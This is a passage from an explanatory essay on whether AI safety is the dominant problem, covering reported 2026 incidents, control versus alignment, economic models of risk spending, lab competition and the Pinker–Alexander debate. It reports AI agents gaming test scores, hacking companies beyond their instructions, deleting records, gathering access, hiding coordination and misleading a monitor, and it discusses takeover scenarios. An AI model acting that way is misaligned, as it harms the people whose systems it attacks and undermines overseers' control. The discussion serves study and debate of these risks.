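The security explanation also doesn't account for why the agents took the opportunity that negligent security gave them. Sancho, writing in August, answers that the models pursued the objectives they had been given, and that Claude believed it was in an isolated environment. Anthropic later withdrew that account of what Claude believed. In the OpenAI case, "the objectives they had been given" could mean a high score or the instructions for earning it, and the agents pursued the score at the expense of the instructions.

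### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

A third group objects to how people describe the incidents. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that the company's models "went rogue", although OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in the article, referred to "a significant security incident". Glyn Moody of Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

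The word does suggest a machine that has turned on its makers, but these agents were mostly trying to pass a test that people had set. The panel's phrase about agents adopting "goals of their own" can be criticized for the same reason, though it has some basis, because OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group instead.

Anthropic's change of mind also shows the danger of inferring a model's motives from its words. Anthropic went wrong in its July explanation by treating what Claude wrote about the simulation as proof of what Claude believed. But correcting that error made the incident look more serious.

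Misalignment, as defined at the start, is about how a system behaves, so even someone who thinks software has no motives can ask how often agents ignore their instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records, and the loss is the same however journalists describe it. Better language would reduce confusion, but it wouldn't settle whether the underlying problem is alignment or security.

Some sceptics suspect that the companies disclosed the incidents for publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mocked the disclosure as a boast that Anthropic had outdone OpenAI. A reputation for powerful products may well help a company. But OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run. Such delays are expensive, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

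### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that these are primarily security incidents. They also agree with safety researchers that preventing more such incidents is urgent and that nobody has fully solved the problem.

They mainly recommend *control*, which means limiting what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. They also want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, which would give companies a stronger reason to turn on monitors they already have.

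They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, partly because the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding it. They argue that this supports their broader view that AI progress is continuous enough for society to adapt.

One reply is that security controls may stop working on more capable agents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. Anthropic argues that Claude should behave well even when all other protections have failed.

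Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about detection is also questionable, since these clumsy agents went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic did not find its earliest incident, from January, until August. It found the other three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Techdirt also reports that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI seems to have known for months without disclosing it.

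They could fairly answer that the companies had hardly been monitoring their agents, which more investment in control would change. That seems right for agents like these, because turning on an existing monitor is quicker than discovering how to train a model that never needs one. The case for relying mainly on control is weaker for an agent that can mislead its monitor. Mythos 5 misled one kind of monitor, although as far as Anthropic could tell it wasn't trying to.

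### What the incidents add to the five-step argument

The incidents strongly support step 1, that agents are becoming more capable and acting with less supervision. Agents worked for days, divided up the labour and broke into well-resourced companies without anyone directing them. The incidents also support the part of step 2 about autonomy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things as a group that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

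The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work. The agents were asked to hack, without the usual safeguards against it, and OpenAI's case involved tens of thousands of agents, many with impossible tasks. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in everyday use. When it widened its search to about 481 million records, it found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. That is somewhat reassuring, although most of the agents in those records probably had neither the opportunity nor any reason to attack anyone.

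Agents can also be given impossible tasks outside hacking tests. A manager might ask an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts without knowing that a missing invoice makes it impossible. The agent should stop and say so, but one trained to keep going until it gets a good score might invent the invoice.

Step 3 is the claim that safeguards do not keep pace with capability. OpenAI's idle monitor is evidence that companies were slow to use safeguards, which is different from lacking safeguards that work. The panel's remark that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities does not distinguish between these problems. The difference may not matter to a victim, but slow use calls for stricter rules and better management, while a lack of working safeguards calls for research that might not succeed.

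The incidents offer the least support for step 4, on catastrophic or irreversible harm. The known damage was mainly exposed data, stolen credentials and deleted records, which is bad for the people affected but far from catastrophic. Hugging Face and OpenAI were able to shut the agents out once they understood what was happening.

It is harder to judge how well people would have coped with a more determined attack. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, had stopped more than a day before the company locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those agents' runs, but don't know why.

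As for step 5, a break-in at Hugging Face can't show whether safety matters more than lost jobs or biased decisions. Many people still took the incidents as a reason to slow AI development.

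## What it would mean for safety to be the dominant problem

People who call for slower AI development usually assume that safety should come before other things they want from AI. But they can mean at least four different things when they call safety the dominant problem:

- *The largest expected loss.* Safety failures could do more harm than any other problem with AI, after weighting each harm by its probability.
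- *A precondition.* The benefits of AI can't last unless AI is safe.
- *The main obstacle.* Doubts about safety hold people back from using AI more than anything else does.
- *The best use of the next euro.* An extra euro, or an extra researcher, would do more good in safety than anywhere else in AI.

A problem can be dominant in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a town of 100,000 people might face two dangers, either of which would kill everyone. The first has a 10% chance, and no research can reduce it. The second has a 0.1% chance, and €1 million of research would remove it. The expected loss is 10,000 lives from the first danger and 100 from the second. But the town should spend its next €1 million on the second, because that would save 100 lives on average, while research on the first would save none.

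The other two senses don't settle the matter either. Surviving both dangers is a precondition for everything else the town wants to do. And if both come from a chemical plant whose customers don't know about them, neither is an obstacle to the plant's business.

Even if research can't reduce the larger danger, the town could still close the plant. The 10% figure is then a strong argument for closing it but gives no reason to do research. People who worry about AI disagree in a similar way about whether to study the risk or stop creating it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so building it is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice".

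### The largest expected loss

This argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. There is a real chance that AI will cause human extinction or something close to it.
2. That loss would be far larger than any other harm from AI.
3. The importance of a possible harm is its probability multiplied by its size.
4. Catastrophe is therefore the largest expected loss from AI, even if it is unlikely.

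A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the population of France. Even a 0.1% chance amounts to 8 million.

Irreversibility supports premise 2. If a bank discovers that its lending model rejects good applicants from one district, it can correct the model and compensate some of those applicants, and other banks can learn from the mistake. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake or learn from it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that when the harm from a new technology is irreversible, delaying its adoption can be best.

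Support for premise 1 often comes from researchers' personal estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). GDN Online reports that he considered the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon start to improve itself.

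Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several other estimates. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people could then die. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

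Averaging these estimates would make little sense because they describe different events. Hubinger's is for everyone dying within ten years. Amodei's could include outcomes that most people survive. Christiano gave no number in November, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Critics also question whether such probabilities mean anything.

Premise 3 ignores the lives AI might save. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI could halve that number, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million more deaths. If the same delay reduced the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, it would save 40 million lives on average. Both assumptions are invented, but they show that a delay can also do irreversible harm, and that whether it saves lives overall can depend on fairly small changes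 in numbers nobody knows.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied this trade-off. He asked what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. Jones (2025) summarised the results in a presentation:

- People for whom every doubling of income is equally valuable would accept a 33% risk.
- People who gain less from extra wealth as they get richer would accept 2% or less. They already live well, and a fourth television adds little to their lives.
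- If AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%, because they would be exchanging one risk of death for another.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much lower limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their baseline, society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even if the technology would raise economic growth to 30% a year.

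Such different results don't justify ignoring the risk. If Hubinger is right, the risk far exceeds the 2% and 0.28% limits. But it could still be within the 33% limit, or within the 25% limit for a technology that halves death rates, at least for people who care only about their own prospects. Anyone who also cares whether humanity continues should accept less risk.

### A precondition for everything else

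The precondition argument is that AI's benefits can last only if people survive and remain in control of their future, that unsafe AI could end either, and that people should secure whatever their other goals depend on before pursuing those goals. This argument doesn't require ranking harms by size.

This argument is more persuasive for distant benefits than for present ones. A cure ten years away is worth much less if nobody will be alive to use it, but if a radiologist uses AI to find a tumour this week, the patient benefits whatever happens in 2035.

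The final step is the most doubtful, because a precondition only has to be met well enough. A car needs working brakes before anyone drives it, but the manufacturer needn't spend more on brakes than on the engine. AI's benefits also depend on electricity and on the absence of nuclear war. Safety deserves priority now only if it is below the necessary level and further work would raise it.

Useful safety research may in turn require models with some capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those problems in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

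The precondition argument is most useful when it concerns timing. Safety research has to produce results before AI becomes dangerous enough to need them, and money can't always speed up the research. An experiment may depend on the result of the previous one, and outside experts need time to check both.

Suppose the necessary research will take four years, but dangerous systems are three years away. Doubling the budget won't help if the steps have to happen in sequence. Slowing capability progress by a third would put those systems four and a half years away, leaving enough time to finish the research.

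Amodei makes a similar case and gives two reasons for wanting to slow down in 2026. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could, in his view, have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to advance alignment.

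Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could verify its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei does not want to stop training models. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself.

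Slowing down could fail if safety research depends on better AI. In the four-year example, slower progress gives researchers a margin of only six months. If weaker AI assistants delay the safety research by more than that, it will again finish too late. A slowdown could avoid some of this delay by restricting the most dangerous capabilities while letting safety researchers use the best available tools, but that would be harder to arrange than slowing all AI development.

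### The main obstacle to using AI

A company might put safety first for commercial reasons, even if it cared nothing about catastrophe. It would sell more if customers trusted its agents with more work. If distrust is the main thing holding customers back, making agents safer will increase sales more than making them more capable.

The claim that safety is the dominant problem is clearly true in part. Doubts about whether agents are reliable and secure have become a barrier to their adoption, and safety problems can stop a developer from releasing a product. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks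 it was authorised to do.

The decision shows that a company under intense competitive pressure will sometimes hold back a model on safety grounds. It is weaker evidence that safety is the main obstacle to using AI. Many people were already using OpenAI's other models, and the company released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers didn't wait long for a replacement. OpenAI also set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Jasper Jackson argued in the publication Transformer that scrapping the model seemed right, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to decide.

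The commercial argument assumes, questionably, that distrust is the biggest obstacle to adoption. A hospital may trust an AI system and still not use it because its records are on paper, its staff have no time for training, or the system costs too much. Showing that safety is the main obstacle would require comparing it with all of these, and the answer would probably differ between a hospital and a software company.

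The safety problems that customers notice may also differ from the most dangerous ones. A hotel will get rid of an agent that double-books rooms, but it may keep one that books every room correctly and would deceive its owner only in a rare situation that never arises there. Commercial pressure will probably fix the double bookings without anyone arguing that safety should come first. It may do nothing about the deception, and if the fixed agent sells well, many more businesses will be exposed to that risk.

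### The best use of the next euro

Someone deciding where to donate or what career to pursue needs to know what *additional* effort would achieve. The argument for safety goes like this.

1. A failure of safety could do enormous harm.
2. More work on safety would make such a failure less likely.
3. Safety receives little money and few people compared with the harm at stake, so many of the most useful projects still need doing.
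4. An extra euro therefore does more good in safety than elsewhere in AI.

Premise 3 is the argument from *neglect*. The first people to enter a field can usually choose the most promising projects, and later arrivals take what is left. If each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, an extra €1 billion in a field that already spends €1 billion achieves as much as an extra €50 billion in a field that already spends €50 billion.

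Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) gives some figures on how the company divides its effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

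In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in the journal *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to increase its 6% more than fivefold to reach a third. But the proposal concerned money, while the 6% measures computing power, which is only part of a research budget. Some safety work, such as designing a test or interviewing the people who use an agent, needs many hours of skilled labour and little computing. The proposed third also covers ethical use, so it is broader than safety alone. The 6% covers a single week, which ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so Anthropic's allocation may have changed since.

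Safety research can also grow quickly without gaining any share of the total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). This spending covers more than research, so 6% of it would not be a sensible estimate of the safety budget. But if research computing grew at a similar rate and safety kept its 6%, both safety researchers and the much larger group working on everything else would have about four times as much computing power after a year.

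The argument from neglect needs premise 2, which none of these figures establishes. A field may have few researchers because nobody knows what they should do. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which might mean that research is urgent or that the next billion spent on it would achieve little.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which made them better at following instructions. It also made chatbots more useful and so helped create the industry that now worries him. Donors who want to reduce risk therefore need to consider how a project would affect capability as well as safety. Research on containment, for example, is less likely to speed up dangerous progress than research on making agents more persistent in their tasks.

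### Jones's model of how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to combine the size of the risk with the value of extra effort. Its model starts from a figure US government agencies use when they write safety rules, about $10 million for each death prevented.

At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual output per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of that output.

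This is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to *spend* also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones imagines a typical American who divides income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk from AI. Other people will develop AI in any case. After ten years, it either kills everyone or the danger passes. The person is selfish and places no value on future generations. The best division of income then satisfies

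*safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is roughly 180 years at about $56,000 a year. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for effectiveness. With that value and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. This rough calculation suggests spending at least 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's annual output.

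The full model allows effectiveness to fall as spending rises. Its central assumption can be written as

*remaining risk = R(1 − m) + Rm(1 − k)ᶻ*

- R is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones's baseline is 1%.
- m is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. The baseline is half.
- k is the share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. The baseline is also half.
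- z is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

With these values, the best choice for a typical American is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP and reduces the risk by a third, from 1% to 0.67%.

The next table shows how the answer varies when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
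|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

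The answer depends mainly on the size of the risk, how much of it spending can remove and at what cost, and how much people value their own lives and those of future generations. More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending one year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, people can stop spending sooner because less of that risk remains.

The model also leads to the same conclusion as the example of the town with two dangers. If no spending can reduce a 10% risk, the best amount to spend on it is zero. The best amount to spend on a 0.1% risk is also zero at the baseline level of effectiveness, but it would be above zero if research could remove the risk cheaply enough.

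Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in about one-third. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The 8.1% averages the best choices of people who each know which situation they are in. It is not quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing its situation, and the best single budget could be higher or lower. A government could also start with a smaller programme, measure the effect and then decide whether to expand it, but the model doesn't include that option.

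A more serious weakness is that nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so Jones had to assume a range. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), and no one knows what safety researchers could do with so much. The first few billion might achieve far more than the model assumes, and the last hundred billion might achieve almost nothing.

But part of the cost of making AI safer could be slower growth from AI, in addition to spending on researchers. Jones compares the risk from AI to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, mostly by limiting economic activity. This makes the large figures easier to understand, because a country could give up several percent of GDP by accepting slower growth even if it didn't know how to spend that much on research.

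The same caution about effectiveness applies to Growiec and Prettner's figures. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even with the low estimates of that risk they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But the 10% is the price of making a good outcome certain, which no one claims to be able to do. Existing safety budgets may well be much too small, but showing that requires some evidence of what a larger budget would achieve.

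### Competition between developers

Even a company that accepts Jones's reasoning may spend too little on safety. Suppose it can earn an extra €10 billion by skipping a year of safety work, but doing so adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world €100 trillion. The expected cost is €100 billion, ten times the gain, but nearly all of it falls on other people. Holding back may also seem pointless if a rival is going to skip the year anyway.

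Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. He told Gilson that a company might also tell itself it should stay in the race because it is more careful than the others.

Jacob Coxon described much the same reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In his statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for US companies to agree to slow down. He added that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary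 ban on improving what models can do.

Benton (2026) also says, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist is among those who say the global AI race needs to slow down or stop.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but argues that it can also improve safety. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to recruits, but less so for a year's delay, which would give rivals a chance to overtake.

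Amodei's critics doubt that he should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an uncontrolled race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leading company could benefit from a speed limit that keeps its rivals behind it. The proposal may still be right, but this possible benefit is a good reason for governments, not companies, to set and enforce the limit. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the company's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates.

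If companies underinvest in safety mainly because of competition, giving one of them more money for safety may not be enough. It could spend the money and still release its next model too early. The next euro might then do more good if spent on inspectors, or on people to negotiate an agreement between rivals.

The same question arises for talent. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. Writing in Transformer, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work at these companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company,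 or the United States, has to win because its rivals would be worse.

Bengio has an interest in the matter because he also invited researchers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. He acknowledges that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. If the most cautious researchers leave, the people who remain may be less willing to hold back a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

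Joe Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR suggests a compromise in which researchers can examine the company's models without working for it. METR now has evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, though for now this access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

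## The objection that the risks are overstated

Many critics accept that AI will become very capable but expect much less harm than safety researchers fear. They mainly dispute step 4 of the argument, that some of the possible harms are catastrophic or irreversible. A critic can accept that agents will keep breaking into computers and still expect nothing worse than expensive damage.

The predictions these critics reject are extreme. In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether by killing them, enslaving them or causing collateral damage such as a major war. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) quotes this estimate and says that few people outside a small community take such warnings very seriously. The cognitive scientist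 Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, rejects extinction by 2030 as a fantasy. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also grants that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The fullest recent debate is between Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI waits until people think they have solved alignment, then gives them cures for most diseases. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment. Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

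On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), arguing that such contests reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence but still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November. Four days later he continued the argument in a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

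Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) points out that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it. Alexander's opposition to a ban is conditional. He thinks that if alignment research falls short, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

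Their main disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) quotes a definition that fits this view: "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A system might have much of that ability in one environment and hardly any in another.

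Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his own argument needs only common sense. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human level.

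Alexander also reviews Pinker's record on AI in his letter. In 2022 the two debated whether larger language models would keep getting better. Aaronson (2022) recalled in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two, for example. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". By the time Alexander wrote his letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

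This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do. Alexander's other evidence is weaker. He argues that machines have something like general intelligence, because the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. But AI skills could rise together because each generation of models gets more data and computing power, just as children with bigger feet know more words since both grow with age. Alexander may not need the point, however. If all the skills that matter for causing harm keep improving, it makes little difference whether they come from one general ability or many separate ones.

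Pinker's claim that the need for observation and experiment limits AI still holds, though his forecasts were bad. The limit matters least in mathematics, since a proof about fluid flow needs no laboratory. Finding out whether a new drug damages the liver still requires waiting for tests on livers. Hacking is closer to mathematics, since an agent can try a thousand attacks in an afternoon and see immediately which ones work. The limit should therefore slow AI much more in biology than in computer crime, and the evidence of harm is indeed much more direct for computer crime.

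### Motive and power

Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun have argued that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Humans have both because they descend from animals that competed for food, mates and status. A company that builds a system to plan delivery routes has no reason to give it a wish to dominate.

The usual reply is that power helps with almost any goal, as Bengio and colleagues argued in their case against superintelligent agents. The best-known illustration is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up using human bodies as raw material. Pinker names it first among the scenarios he finds preposterous. It is a thought experiment about how even a harmless goal can make power useful, though it would be silly as a forecast.

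Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept a conditional version of this objection. Whether a system pursues extra resources or a longer running time depends on how it works and on its constraints, so not every capable AI must seek power. For example, an agent that answers a hotel's email has a goal, but if it never plans beyond the next message, it has no reason to seek access to the hotel's bank account.

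The agents that attacked Hugging Face did plan further ahead, and took over servers in pursuit of a test score. This is fairly good evidence that capable agents can gather power as a means to an end, but much weaker evidence that they would keep it against determined opposition or seek it on the scale that *AI 2027* describes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A brilliant strategist locked in a room has capability but little power. Power depends on money, machinery, permissions and people's cooperation, and society can withhold these without reducing the system's capability. Pinker similarly treats AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse.

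Alexander expects people to hand the power over. They could do so for sensible reasons. Suppose a port lets an AI system schedule its cranes. The system saves money, rival ports adopt it too, and after ten years nobody on the staff remembers how to schedule cranes by hand. The port can still cut the electricity, but it would have to close, which makes Pinker's insurance less useful.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a separate route to disaster that requires no attack or sudden crisis. People transfer authority to AI, gradually lose their influence over events, and finally lose any realistic way to get it back. But they stress that delegation alone does not lead to that last stage, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. The port could check whether it still has those means by running the cranes without AI for one day each year.

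Pinker's safeguard depends on people still being able to withdraw AI, while Alexander's fear assumes they will lose that ability. Argument alone cannot settle which will happen, but researchers could measure how quickly organisations lose such abilities.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Even a powerful AI that tried to exterminate humanity would find it difficult. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how difficult. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed. The table gives their conclusions, as Vermeer reports them in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

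| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or irradiate all usable farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Plausibly | Several pathogens together might be almost 100% lethal, but isolated communities could escape them |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in sufficient quantity | A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable |

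The figures for disease show how far extinction is from ordinary catastrophe. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. (The 800,000 might struggle more than their number suggests, since a city of a million would have only about 100 of them.)

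The quantity of greenhouse gas needed is less reassuring, because it is smaller than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year. Such gases can last hundreds or thousands of years, and industry already knows how to make them. The AI's difficulty would be organising production on that scale without international monitors noticing.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

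- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on after society had collapsed and nobody was left to maintain it.

If one kind of ability would satisfy several of these requirements, a long list of them makes extinction look less likely than it is. If each of the four had a 10% chance of being met, and they were independent, all four would be met in only one case in 10,000. But a system that could persuade hundreds of people to hide a chemical plant could probably also work out how to run one. If the four were always met together, the chance would be 10%, a thousand times higher.

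The team tested known methods, so a believer in superintelligence can object that a much more capable system would invent others. This may be true, but nobody can assess methods that haven't been thought of yet. Vermeer says that extinction by AI would be immensely difficult and couldn't happen by accident, but he does not think the possibility absurd. He also thinks that someone might create an AI with all four abilities without intending to.

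The analysis considers only extinction. Vermeer says a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic, but in the table it counts as a failure for the AI because some people would survive. Step 4 of the argument for safety requires only that some harms be catastrophic or irreversible. A disease that killed one person in ten, or about 820 million people, would meet that condition.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes. In *extinction*, every human dies. In *irreversible civilisational collapse*, people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In *permanent disempowerment*, people may live in comfort but have lost all meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it. A sceptic who shows that extinction is nearly impossible still has to address the other two.

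Their paper is equally demanding of people who predict disaster. It breaks the path from an accident or attack to an existential outcome into stages:

1. AI contributes to something hazardous.
2. This has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. Attempts to preserve what is left, or to recover, fail too.

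Each stage needs its own evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for the first two, on a small scale, but it does not show that such an attack would spread across the world's computers or that the world could not recover if it did.

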